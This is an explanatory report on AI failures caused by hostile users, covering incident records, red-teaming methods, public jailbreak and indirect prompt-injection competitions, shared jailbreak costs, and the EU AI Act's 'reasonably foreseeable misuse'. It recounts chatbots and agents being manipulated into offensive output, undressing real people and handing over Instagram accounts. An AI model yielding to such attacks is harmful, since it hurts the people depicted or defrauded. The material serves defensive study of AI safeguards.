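Gaming hardly appears in any of these collections because it seldom makes the news. Almost 2,000 résumés at hireEZ alone contained hidden text, which is more than the number of incidents in the AI Incident Database by July 2026. Few of these attempts would have interested a journalist, and employers would not have known about most of them.

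Victims often can't tell that a hostile user was involved. A ban caused by mass reporting, for example, may look like an ordinary moderation mistake if it reaches a database at all. Companies know more, but Trout, Koyejo and colleagues note in *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) that concern for their reputation discourages them from disclosing failures. Booth adds that the EU's AI Act and a Californian law require developers to report only the most serious incidents.

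Failures that involve no hostile user also go unrecorded. An invented fact in an office memo or a slightly unfair credit decision rarely makes the news, and Huwyler attributes the low number of bias cases in his sample to this. These missing errors make hostile users' share look too high, the opposite of the effect of the missing gaming cases. The total number of AI mistakes must be very large, so hostile users' share of a complete record might well be even smaller than the 1% to 4% above.

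News coverage favours striking events and topics people are already arguing about. Hoffmann suspects that this inflates the recorded share of human misuse relative to harm from working systems deployed in the wrong place. The recorded share also depends on where editors search. Atherton spent part of early 2026 searching news and fact-checking services in southeastern Europe, and many of the cases he added were fake medical advertisements. Fact-checkers write about fakes, so searching their work will raise the share of deepfakes, regardless of what other failures occur in those countries.

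What counts as one incident can distort the share further. Fake advertisements featuring Croatian public figures each received their own number in the AI Incident Database. Under the registry's rules, by contrast, one campaign or victim event is a single record regardless of how many people it affects, so the takeover of thousands of Instagram accounts would count the same as the deletion of one folder of family photos.

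Some recorded incidents never happened as described. Faked screenshots of chatbots make hostile users look more successful than they are, while human mistakes reported in headlines as AI failures can make hostile users' share of incidents look smaller. Wang and colleagues checked 253 reports of agent incidents against the most detailed sources they could find. They corrected 76, could not confirm seven and found that the sources contradicted two. According to a headline in one of those two cases, an AI agent had deleted a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error.

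Even an accurate report can lack the facts needed to apply the rule. More than a third of the incidents since 2023 involve an unknown AI developer, according to Booth. A report about a fake video may name the site where it spread but not the tool that made it. Without the tool's name, nobody can tell whether the user had to get around its safeguards or used an app built to make fake videos.

### Incidents without a count of use

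Hostile users could cause a growing share of incidents even while each use of AI becomes safer. To calculate the rate of incidents per use, we need to know how much people use these systems, just as we need to know the miles driven to calculate road deaths per mile.

Trout and colleagues tried to measure generative AI incidents relative to usage from 2023 to 2025. To count incidents, they combined the AI Incident Database with lawsuits and the figures that OpenAI and Anthropic publish about banned accounts and removed content. To measure usage, they combined numbers of users, messages and processed text with business spending. Incidents roughly doubled each year, while usage grew by about 350% a year on average. The ratio of incidents to usage fell by more than 80% over the period, and it fell in 44 of the 45 versions they calculated by leaving out different sources.

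The researchers say this is not an incident rate. They count attacks that companies stopped, harms that people suffered and claims that courts had not decided. More press attention or better detection raises the count. The researchers also have only three yearly figures. The result is reasonable evidence that recorded incidents are growing more slowly than use, but it doesn't separate incidents caused by hostile users from the rest.

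One comparison uses only OpenAI's data. Between 2024 and 2025, the company's moderation actions and the reports it handled grew 5.1 times, while daily messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8 times. Incidents per message therefore fell by only about 12%, much less than in the combined index. Part of the difference may be because OpenAI sees problems that journalists never hear about, but it may also have become better at finding them.

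The most useful missing number is how common hostile users are. Suppose they cause 4% of a chatbot's failures. If they take part in 1% of its conversations, a hostile conversation is about four times as likely to end in failure as an ordinary one. If they take part in only 0.1%, it is about 42 times as likely. In the first case, the company might do better to work on ordinary mistakes. In the second, its main problem could be that almost anyone who tries to break the chatbot succeeds. Companies could estimate the number from their conversation logs, which outsiders cannot see.

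## What testing before launch can show

Before launch, a company has no logs of people using its product, so it has to guess what hostile users will do, usually by having testers play their part. These tests are good at finding common weaknesses but much worse at ruling out rare ones, which matters for a product that people will use a hundred million times.

### From friendly users to red teams

Ethics Unwrapped's *A.I. & Trust* (2025) recounts that Microsoft's user studies of Tay in 2016 focused on pleasant conversations rather than attacks. ETS had already invited writers to try to fool its essay scorer 15 years earlier.

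*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) traces the term "red team" to the American military of the 1960s, where a red team acted out how the Soviet Union might behave and a blue team stood for the United States. Computer security specialists later borrowed the term for exercises that imitate an attacker. Microsoft set up an AI red team in 2018. At first, it looked mostly for conventional security holes and for ways to fool older kinds of machine learning.

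Red teaming became much better known with the first large chatbots. Feffer and colleagues compared six exercises from that period and found three kinds of team.

- **Experts:** OpenAI (for GPT-4), Microsoft (for Bing Chat) and Anthropic (for Claude 2) recruited specialists in relevant fields and put few limits on their time.
- **Crowds:** Anthropic paid crowdworkers to attack its first Claude model, and people attending the hacker conference DEF CON attacked various models.
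- **Language models:** DeepMind used language models to write attacks on its own model, Gopher.

The crowd testers had little time, and some kept returning to topics where harmful replies were easy to get, so harder topics may have gone untested. DeepMind's method relied on a classifier to spot offensive replies, and a classifier recognises only the kinds of offence in its training data.

Feffer and colleagues found no agreement on what red teaming should cover, who should do it, what counts as success or what to publish afterwards. A US presidential order from the same period mentioned red teaming eight times without settling these questions. Only three of the six exercises they studied led to published examples of harmful behaviour. The researchers accepted that companies might be using red teaming well in private, but thought that presenting it as the answer to every risk verged on "security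 theater", measures that reassure people without protecting them.

Some of this has improved since 2024. Public competitions now have written success criteria, and government testers publish some of their findings. But FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, complained in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that developers described their safeguards in their own terms, usually by comparing a model with the version before it. A customer can't tell from such a comparison whether the new model is harder to break than a competitor's, or hard enough to break.

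*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) draws eight lessons from more than 80 operations that Microsoft's red team had carried out on over 100 products by October 2024. It recommends starting with the harm a product could do and working back to the ways an attacker might cause it. Simple tricks often work as well as mathematically optimised attacks, and real attackers mostly use them. The paper also recommends testing the whole product, because the weakness may lie in a filter, a database or outdated ordinary software.

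In one test, a model usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities but often complied when the same instructions appeared in a picture. Testers who only typed would have judged it much safer. This is one of five cases in a paper on Microsoft's own products, so the paper shows what testers can find but not how much they miss. The testers only report problems, and the people who build each product have to fix them.

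As the number of products grew, the team could no longer test everything by hand, so it built PyRIT, a program that writes variations of an attack, sends them and scores the replies. A language model may answer the same question differently each time, so repeating an attack automatically also shows how often it works. Bullwinkel and colleagues found automatic scoring good enough for hate speech but less reliable in medicine, hacking and weapons, where they needed specialists to judge the replies. They also wanted people to decide which harms to look for.

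### What a clean result proves

Suppose that a company runs n independent trials and sees no failures. If each trial fails with probability p, the chance of a clean result is

(1 − p)ⁿ

The company can be 95% confident that p is below the value that makes this expression equal 0.05, which is approximately

3 ÷ n

After 10,000 clean trials, the failure rate could still be 3 in 10,000, which would mean 30,000 failures over 100 million uses. The test can't distinguish that from none. If the failures were stolen accounts, 30,000 of them would be far more serious than the same number of rude replies.

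The table gives the chance that a weakness appears at least once.

| How often the weakness appears | In 10,000 tests | In 10 million uses |
|---|---|---|
| Once in 1,000 tries | 99.995% | Practically certain |
| Once in 100,000 tries | 9.5% | Practically certain |
| Once in a million tries | 1% | 99.995% |
| Once in 100 million tries | 0.01% | 9.5% |

A weakness that works once in a million tries will almost certainly get through the test and almost certainly appear after launch.

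Running more tests helps, but slowly. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, a company needs 3 million trials without a failure. Someone who read one reply a minute would need 50,000 hours, or about 25 years of full-time work, to check them. Software is much faster, but it makes mistakes. A checker that wrongly flags one reply in 1,000 would produce 3,000 false alarms, and one that can't recognise a particular harm would miss it however often the model caused it.

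### Why hostile users do better than chance

This calculation also assumes that users, like the testers, make independent random attempts. But a hostile user who gets a refusal changes the request and tries again, and one who succeeds may post the method for others to copy, as people did on Jailbreak Chat.

In 100 million random uses, a one-in-a-million weakness would cause about 100 failures. If one of those 100 people posted what they typed, 50,000 others tried it, and it worked for half of them, there would be 25,000 more failures. A test that measured the original rate perfectly would still underestimate the total by a factor of about 250.

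In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan AI ran a public competition with support from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules. The agents ran on 22 models in 44 simulated settings, such as shopping for a customer or handling medical records. The great majority of attempts failed, but participants eventually got every model to break the rules in every setting they tried.

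The organisers then collected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them against 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. One attempt from the collection succeeded in between a fifth and three fifths of the settings, depending on the model. For most models, ten attempts were enough in nearly all settings. Because these attacks had already worked on at least one model, the result is a poor guide to what a beginner could do alone, but a fair guide to what a beginner could do after an expert had shared such a collection.

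A second competition tested indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker plants text in something the agent reads. The agent's final reply also had to show no sign of the attack. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports about 272,000 attempts by 464 people on 13 models, all of which failed at least sometimes. Fewer than one attempt in 100 worked against the most resistant model, but participants still beat it in more than a third of the scenarios they tried. A company that looked only at the low success rate would not expect this.

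Successes against most models came at a fairly steady rate, so the attackers did not run out of ideas during the competition. Against some models the rate jumped, apparently when someone found a text that others could reuse or that worked in many scenarios. One participant's text, with small changes, worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. A red team of average ability could easily have missed it. The attacks that beat the most resistant model also worked on the other models around half the time or more, so a method developed against one company's product can threaten its competitors too.

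Dziemian and colleagues warn that their success rates are higher than real attackers would achieve with a single planted text. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to trigger, whereas someone who plants text on a web page usually has to guess. But participants could not continue the conversation after the agent replied, and a real attacker may have more than a few weeks. Some of the researchers worked for companies whose models they tested, but participants saw the models under random false names, which makes favouritism less likely. Like most tests for agents, both competitions looked only for failures that an attacker causes.

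Governments have also organised exercises for the general public. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes a NIST pilot in autumn 2024, open to people across the United States, and a Singapore-led challenge on bias in nine countries and languages. These exercises can find failures that specialists working in English might not recognise.

Bug bounties extend this kind of search beyond launch. The company pays outsiders who report a way past its safeguards, which gives them a reason to tell the company rather than post it on a forum. The 2025 competition suggests that this can be cheap, since its prizes totaled $171,800 for more than 62,000 successful attacks, or less than $3 each. But a bounty mostly attracts people who want the money more than the forbidden answer. Someone using a jailbreak to run scams would lose the use of it by reporting it.

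### Forecasting failures nobody has seen

A prompt that a model refuses almost every time may still have a small chance of getting a harmful answer. A developer can calculate that chance from the probabilities the model gives to each token of the answer, without waiting for the answer to appear. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use these small chances to estimate what will happen when people send many more prompts than were tested.

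Suppose that a prompt's chance of success is 10 to the power −x, so that x = 4 means one in 10,000. Jones and colleagues found that the most dangerous prompts tend to follow a pattern:

x(n) = C × n⁻ᵏ

Here x(n) is the value for the most dangerous prompt expected among n prompts. The constants C and k come from fitting the formula to the ten most dangerous prompts in the test.

For example, suppose the most dangerous prompt in 100 has a one in 100 million chance of success (x = 8), and the most dangerous in 1,000 has a one in 10,000 chance (x = 4). Each tenfold increase in the number of prompts halves x, so the most dangerous prompt in 10,000 should work one time in 100, and the most dangerous in 100,000 one time in ten. If the company had sent each of its 1,000 test prompts once, it would almost certainly have seen only refusals.

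Once people share a prompt, the number of failures depends on how often that prompt causes one, not on the average failure rate across all prompts. This makes the most dangerous prompt particularly important.

Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic and tested the method on its Claude models. For each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, they had a language model write 100,000 prompts asking how to make it. They made forecasts from small samples of these prompts and compared them with the results from much larger samples. When they used 900 prompts to forecast results for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% were that close.

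With a margin of error of a factor of ten, a forecast of one in 100 could mean anything from one in ten to one in 1,000. Overestimating the risk may delay a launch unnecessarily, but underestimating it gives the company false confidence. The method underestimated the risk only 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the prompts.

These forecasts mostly concerned one exact wording of a harmful answer, though a model can give the same information in many ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers instead sampled at least 100 replies to each prompt and counted those that contained a key term. Forecasts of whether any prompt would work more than half the time were correct 75% of the time. This method measures something closer to what a company wants to know, but it takes much more computation.

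The method has a more serious limitation for hostile users, because the larger samples contained the same kind of prompts as the small ones, and nobody changed a prompt in response to a refusal. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt, and that they never forecast more than a thousandfold increase in prompts. They hope the pattern continues at larger scales. The method still improves on the 3 ÷ n rule, which gives the same bound for a model that nearly failed and one that came nowhere near failing. But it can't forecast an attack of a kind missing from the test set, or a harm the developer didn't think to measure.

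### Making attacks more expensive

Bullwinkel and colleagues write that the work of securing AI systems "will never be complete". They think the realistic aim is to make an attack cost more than the attacker would gain. A company does this by attacking its own product, fixing the flaws it finds and attacking it again, as Microsoft did for several rounds with its Phi-3 models. Bullwinkel and colleagues hope prompt injection will become like the buffer overflow, an old type of software flaw that still exists but that programmers have learned to contain.

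Government testing provides some evidence that tests can show how hard a system is to misuse. According to UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, testers found a universal jailbreak, meaning a method that works for many kinds of forbidden request, in every system they tested. But the effort required varied greatly between two systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known method for getting answers about biological weapons from one system, while the other took over seven hours and a new method.

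The comparison shows what a determined company can achieve, but not what most companies do. Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended topics, and AISI found other topics much easier to attack, sometimes on the same model. Basic, publicly available methods still worked on some recent systems. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. The strength of safeguards seemed to depend mostly on how much work the developer had put into them.

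FAR.AI estimated the cost of finding a universal jailbreak, which it defined as one that works on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a field, such as chemistry or hacking. In July 2026 it ran several hundred thousand prompts against four leading models, using a program that combines known jailbreak techniques. Finding a universal jailbreak cost an estimated $58 for Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The program found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and FAR.AI estimated that an attacker would probably have to spend more than $14,000 to find one this way.

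That is consistent with AISI's finding that every system it tested had a universal jailbreak, because the two groups tested different models, and FAR.AI's program recombines popular techniques while AISI's experts can invent new ones. FAR.AI says that a good result does not certify that a model is safe, and that skilled attackers found about ten times as many universal jailbreaks on some models. Its results are most useful for showing which companies have left known attacks unblocked. Some of the techniques that worked came from public forums and took about 15 minutes to find.

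Testing is probably most useful for removing these quick, inexpensive attacks. Most people who want to make a chatbot misbehave for fun will not spend seven hours on it. A high price offers less protection when people can share the attack. If one person spends $14,000 on a jailbreak and 10,000 people use it, the cost is $1.40 each. The company then has to find the jailbreak and block it before it spreads.

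Testing can speed up these repairs. A company that has kept the attacks from earlier tests can run them again after every change and check that a fix for one also stops similar ones. Dziemian and colleagues gave each company involved the attacks that had worked on its models for this purpose. AISI partly credits the progress it saw to companies working harder to find and quickly fix universal jailbreaks. The companies had also added other protections, so the effect of faster repair is hard to isolate.

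Companies can supplement testing by releasing a product in stages. Microsoft's limited preview of Bing exposed problems in long conversations that its internal tests had missed. But a small release, like a small test, can miss rare failures. If 1,000 people each have ten conversations a day, a failure that occurs in one in a million conversations will appear about once every 100 days. With a million users, it will appear about ten times a day. Early users may also be unusually well behaved, particularly if the company chose them.

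Live monitoring of conversations can catch some of the failures that testing misses. Jones and colleagues suggest that a company could keep track of the most dangerous prompt it has received and forecast how much longer it can run the product at low risk. Forecasts based on real conversations would also be less affected by the difference between test prompts and what people actually send. But monitoring depends on recognising a failure when it occurs. When Meta's assistant gave away Instagram accounts, each conversation presumably looked like a customer getting back into their own account.

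## Why companies launch unprepared

Many companies had some warning before hostile users caused their products to fail. The table lists eight launches from 2016 to 2026. It covers Grok's image tool only from January 2026, when X announced limits on it, because xAI may not have objected to what users did before then.

| Launch | Known tests and safeguards | What users did | Time to failure | Earlier warning |
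|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tay, March 2016 | Filters, user studies, stress tests | Dictated offensive tweets | Under 16 hours | Coca-Cola's Twitter campaign |
| Lee Luda, December 2020 | Blocked keywords | Found sexual wording the filter missed | Within about three weeks | Harassment of the company's earlier bots |
| Bing chat, February 2023 | Red teaming, a trial in India | Provoked it in long conversations | About a week | Complaints from the trial in India |
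| Chevrolet dealer's chatbot, 2023 | Unknown | Got it to offer a car for a dollar | About six months | Jailbreaks shared for ChatGPT |
| Microsoft Designer (failed January 2024) | Filters for names and sexual content | Worded requests to avoid the filters | Unknown | Lee Luda's keyword filter |
| Fortnite's Darth Vader, May 2025 | Unknown | Got it to swear and repeat a crude remark | Under an hour | Tay's copied tweets |
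| Grok's image tool with new limits, January 2026 | A ban on undressing real people | Could still get it to undress people | Under two months | Grok's pictures from the weeks before |
| Meta's account assistant (failed April 2026) | A code sent by email | Asked for access to other people's accounts | Unknown | People who posed as owners of Instagram accounts |

Every launch had an earlier warning, but warnings are easy to find in hindsight. By 2023 there had been so many incidents that almost any failure had some precedent. Tay was a close precedent for Darth Vader, which repeated a player's words in much the same way. Lee Luda was a looser one for Designer, since they had little in common except that both relied on blocking certain words.

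### Attacks nobody could predict

After Bing declared its love for a reporter in a long conversation, Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told the reporter that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab" (Fortune, 2023).

Microsoft had tried to find problems before the preview. According to Microsoft's *The new Bing* (2023), it began attacking GPT-4, the model behind Bing, with OpenAI in late summer 2022. They tested the model without added safeguards to see what harmful replies it would give. Experts then attacked Bing itself in several rounds. But there are too many possible conversations to test them all. If people chose among only ten kinds of message at each turn, there would be a million billion different 15-turn conversations.

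Microsoft also had a program simulate a user, following templates experts had written for conversations likely to turn harmful. This method was unlikely to reveal problems the experts hadn't thought of.

However, users had already found the problem. Matsakis (2023), in *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft’s rogue chatbot ‘Sydney’*, reports that Microsoft had been testing a chat feature in India since late 2020, and that in 2022 the chatbot told a user she was "irrelevant and doomed". Scott may still be right about the lab, since this complaint came from someone using the product, but Microsoft had it about three months before the launch.

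Unpredictability can explain why a weakness surprises the first company to encounter it, but not why Fortnite's AI Darth Vader repeated insults nine years after Tay, or why Grok kept generating images that undressed people after weeks of headlines about it.

### Warnings that nobody acted on

Miller and colleagues, ethicists who criticised Tay's launch, had been warning since 2008 about software that learns from the public. Their paper from that year called a developer's ignorance of how its software will behave "itself an ethical lapse". They suspect that Microsoft may have been so keen to learn that it kept Tay online until outside pressure forced it to stop, although they had no direct evidence.

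Matsakis makes a similar case about Bing. She excuses executives for missing a few forum posts, but thinks they should have known that chatbots tend to misbehave when users provoke them, because such stories had become common. Mikhail Parakhin, the Microsoft executive responsible for Bing, first said that the Indian trial had produced "literally zero negative feedback of this type". He later acknowledged that his team had missed some cases. The representative who answered one complaint on Microsoft's forum did not seem to know what it was about. Microsoft seems to have overlooked the complaints rather than knowingly taken the risk.

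Some companies may ignore warnings because preparing would cost them more than failing. Suppose extra testing costs $50,000 and lowers the chance of a public failure from 30% to 10%. The testing pays for itself only if a failure would cost the company more than $250,000, since 20% of $250,000 is $50,000. The dealer's chatbot caused its operator some embarrassment, and Epic fixed Darth Vader in half an hour, so neither company had much reason to spend more. This calculation leaves out harm to other people, such as those who lost their Instagram accounts. Reid Blackman, an AI ethics consultant whom Matsakis cites, argued that it is hopeless to expect companies to make large sacrifices that the law does not require.

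Companies that lose little when a system fails have little reason to prepare better the next time, which explains the repeated failures well. This explanation fits Bing poorly, because Microsoft had spent months on testing and had a lot to lose.

### Designers who imagine friendly users

Designers may prepare for the users they want and assume that experience in one place will carry over to another. Peter Lee's account of Microsoft's chatbot Tay supports this, since the success of its chatbot XiaoIce in China had encouraged the company to try Twitter. According to Motherboard, Lee explained how Microsoft had missed that Twitter is often a hub for abuse.

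Microsoft made a subtler mistake of this kind with its Bing chatbot. Its testers had considered hostile users, but apparently not people who would chat with it for two hours. Yusuf Mehdi, a vice president, told NPR that the company had not expected hours-long conversations that turned personal, according to WHYY's *Microsoft’s new AI chatbot has been saying some ‘crazy and unhinged things’*. After the first week, Microsoft wrote that it had not fully envisioned people using the chat for "social entertainment".

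Meta had a similar problem in July 2026 with a feature that, by default, let people generate images from any public account's Instagram photos. Meta withdrew it within days after protests from creators and an actors' union, saying that it had meant to offer a creative tool and had "missed the mark", according to Business Standard's *What was Meta's Muse AI, the feature pulled days after its launch?* Meta seems to have considered the people making the images but not the people shown in them. This was not a user-triggered failure, since people objected to the feature without anyone having to manipulate it.

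An optimistic view of users explains a company's first failure well, along with similar failures at other companies, whose designers may make the same assumption. It doesn't explain why a company that has already suffered abuse fails again. Microsoft had already dealt with abuse of Tay and Bing when people got around Designer's filters. The explanation also doesn't fit Scatter Lab, which expected people to harass Luda and still relied on a keyword filter.

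### Learning in public

OpenAI releases systems before it knows everything that users will do with them, a practice it calls iterative deployment. It gives a system to a gradually growing number of people, watches how they use it, and improves the safeguards. OpenAI's *Our approach to AI safety* (2023) says that the company cannot predict "all the ways people will abuse" a system, despite extensive testing. OpenAI spent more than six months on the safety of GPT-4 before releasing it, and argued that watching real misuse lets it respond to what people do instead of to theories.

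In May 2023, three months after launching Bing, Microsoft (2023) called real-world testing critical to the product's success. Sarah Bird, who led engineering for responsible AI there, said in CTech's *Bird's eye view* that Bing "was not fully tested until it reached the users" and that her team had designed it to be easy to change. This account is believable because Microsoft had limited access with a waiting list from the start and shortened conversations within ten days, though a company could say the same after any failure to make it look intentional.

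An opinion piece in The Hill compares iterative deployment to a drug company selling a medicine with known safety problems and promising to learn from the patients. Drug companies do test on people, but they start with small numbers of volunteers who know the risks. Bing's preview was somewhat similar, since people had asked to join and could stop using it. But the women in Grok's pictures and the people who lost their Instagram accounts had not volunteered. Iterative deployment is much easier to defend when the people who take part bear most of the risk and the company can undo the damage.

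OpenAI has also disagreed with Miles Brundage, its former head of policy research, about what iterative deployment requires. According to a passage quoted in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, OpenAI said in 2025 that it had at first withheld GPT-2, an early language model, because it then expected very capable AI to arrive suddenly and so treated existing systems with disproportionate caution. Brundage accused it of rewriting history, Fortune (2025) reports. OpenAI had released GPT-2 in stages during 2019, so the cautious approach was also a way of learning from use. A company that wants to learn in public can therefore start with a small group, as Microsoft did with Bing, whereas Epic opened Darth Vader to Fortnite's players all at once.

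Learning from use after launch seems to fix particular attacks much better than it prevents similar ones. Willison (2023) quotes an MIT Technology Review article on how OpenAI had one chatbot attack another and added the successful attacks to ChatGPT's training data. Three years later, according to InternetUA's *ChatGPT генерує жорстокі зображення без прямих вказівок* (2026), the British security company Mindgard got ChatGPT to produce violent and sexualised images by slightly changing a well-known type of request. OpenAI added safeguards, and Mindgard says it then found other ways around them. Mindgard sells this kind of testing, so it has an interest in finding such problems, but OpenAI did not deny this one.

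### Lessons that stay in one place

Bird told CTech that Tay had been "a very important learning experience", and according to the article, Microsoft set up her department as a result. Other companies could not see most of what Microsoft had learned. Matsakis complains that Microsoft did not at first disclose its test of a chatbot in India or the findings, and that large technology companies were becoming more secretive about their AI research. The complaints from India also show that lessons may not be shared even within one company.

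This would explain why the same weaknesses appear at one company after another. However, newspapers around the world covered Tay, and it is hard to believe that nobody at Epic had heard of it. The story that spread was that Twitter users had taught a bot to be racist. Later bots such as Lee Luda and BlenderBot 3 avoided learning immediately from the public. But Epic's Darth Vader also repeated users' words, which was probably the cause of most of Tay's worst tweets. A detailed account of the failure from Microsoft might have helped other designers more than all the press coverage did.

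Companies may not apply even a lesson that everyone can see. The Decoder's *Meta kills Muse Image feature that let anyone generate AI photos* suggests that Meta may have borrowed the idea for its Instagram feature from OpenAI's video app Sora. Sora asked people's permission before others could use their likeness, but Meta's feature did not.

Later in 2026, Meta's Muse chatbot refused to play the adult performer Vanniall in a sexual scene, then played a character with a different name who looked almost identical to her. Vanniall was testing the bot herself, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta's New AI Chatbot Reportedly Sexts While Impersonating Real Women*. Meta replied that the app is for adults and that it does not block legal adult behaviour. Meta did not address consent in its reply, and consent was also the main complaint about the Instagram feature.

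Outside testers can apply what they learn from one company's models to another's. Aliyeva writes in *AI can create bioweapons and plan assassinations* that soon after its work on ChatGPT, Mindgard reported weaknesses in two models made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and Moonshot began an internal review. But these testers usually start work after the launch.

The best explanation for the repeated failures is that companies lose little when they fail and the lessons don't reach the right people. These causes reinforce each other, because a company that loses little from its own failures has little reason to study anyone else's.

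### Launches that held up

Successful launches rarely make the news, so a list of failures exaggerates how often designers misjudge their users. Nobody has counted the launches, and eight failures would be 40% of 20 launches but 2% of 400. Mehdi made this point about Bing's preview, which had reached a million testers, when he called the strange conversations "literally a handful of examples."

He may have understated the problem, because people publish only some of their conversations. Microsoft had said that about 1% of early chats, or 10,000 in every million, ran to 50 messages or more, and the trouble tended to start after about 15 questions. Most of the long chats were presumably unremarkable, but the famous ones are unlikely to be the only ones that went wrong.

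An AI system can also stay out of the news without being robust. Several hundred car dealers used the same chatbot as Chevrolet of Watsonville, and most probably had no trouble because nobody tried to break theirs. Zo and XiaoIce lasted far longer than Tay, but private messages hid Zo's failures and censorship may have protected XiaoIce.

Bing after February 2023 is a better example of a launch that recovered. A month after its launch, OnMSFT judged that shorter conversations and changes to the model seemed to have helped. Zo and Bing both had safeguards that did not depend on the model resisting persuasion. Zo replied privately, so users had no audience, and Bing's shorter conversations gave them less time to manipulate it. Miller and colleagues recommend going further, with designs such as Candid, a social media site whose software scored people's posts and held back the worst. They give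 no evidence of how Candid coped with determined users, but because its software wrote nothing for the public, nobody could have made it publish something offensive of its own.

The record's bias toward failures is a good reason not to conclude that most designers are careless. The bias matters less when judging whether products can withstand persistent attacks, since participants in public competitions have eventually beaten every model they were given. Many of the products that appear to have held up probably never faced that kind of effort.

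### Reasonably foreseeable misuse

The test in the European Union's AI Act is what a company should have expected, which is stricter than what it did expect. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* defines "reasonably foreseeable misuse" as use that departs from a system's intended purpose but may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. The intended purpose is whatever the provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed) describes in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

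The concept matters most for systems the Act calls high-risk, such as programs that mark exams or screen job applicants. The European Commission's *Article 9*, the amended text of the Act's rule on risk management, sets out four steps for providers of these systems.

1. Identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights when people use the system as intended.
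2. Estimate the risks of intended use and of reasonably foreseeable misuse.
3. Evaluate any other risks that appear in data collected after the release.
4. Adopt measures against the risks.

The fourth step covers only risks found in the first, which concerns intended use, so on its own it would let a provider estimate the risk of misuse and do nothing about it. But a later paragraph requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risks identified and evaluated in all the steps, as far as technically feasible, and any remaining risk must be "judged to be acceptable". According to *Recital 65*, an explanatory passage in the Act, providers should also mitigate foreseeable misuse. This should not require specific extra training of the system, though the recital encourages such training where necessary. Providers must also describe foreseeable misuse in the instructions, so that the employer or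 school using the system knows about it.

The testing requirement has a similar gap. Providers must test before release against measures and thresholds they have set in advance, but these only have to suit the system's intended purpose. A provider could perhaps meet much of this requirement by testing only with honest users.

Lawyers and engineers can disagree about whether "reasonably foreseeable misuse" in the EU AI Act covers deliberate attacks on a system. appliedAI Institute's *Risk Management System*, a guide for engineers, says that Article 9 requires an assessment of use outside the intended purpose, "for example by a malicious actor". The Act's definition does not mention motive, and Recital 65 refers to "readily predictable human behaviour". Attacks can be just as predictable as honest mistakes. Teichmann reads the Act as requiring providers to anticipate foreseeable misuse with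 measures that reflect the state of the art, which suggests that the standard rises as people publish new attacks and defences.

Few if any of the eight launches in the table would count as high-risk, so Article 9 probably would not have applied to them. Where it does apply, companies cannot use surprise as an excuse when an attack is well known. A company selling a résumé screener, for instance, could hardly claim that it did not expect applicants to hide text in their résumés.

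The Act is less clear about how specific a prediction has to be. Microsoft could have foreseen that people would try to make Tay offensive without foreseeing every method they would use. The duty to estimate risks suggests that expecting such attempts is enough to require some preparation, but only as much as is feasible. A provider caught by a new method therefore has a reasonable defence the first time. After that, its monitoring data will include the attack, and it has to take the risk into account.
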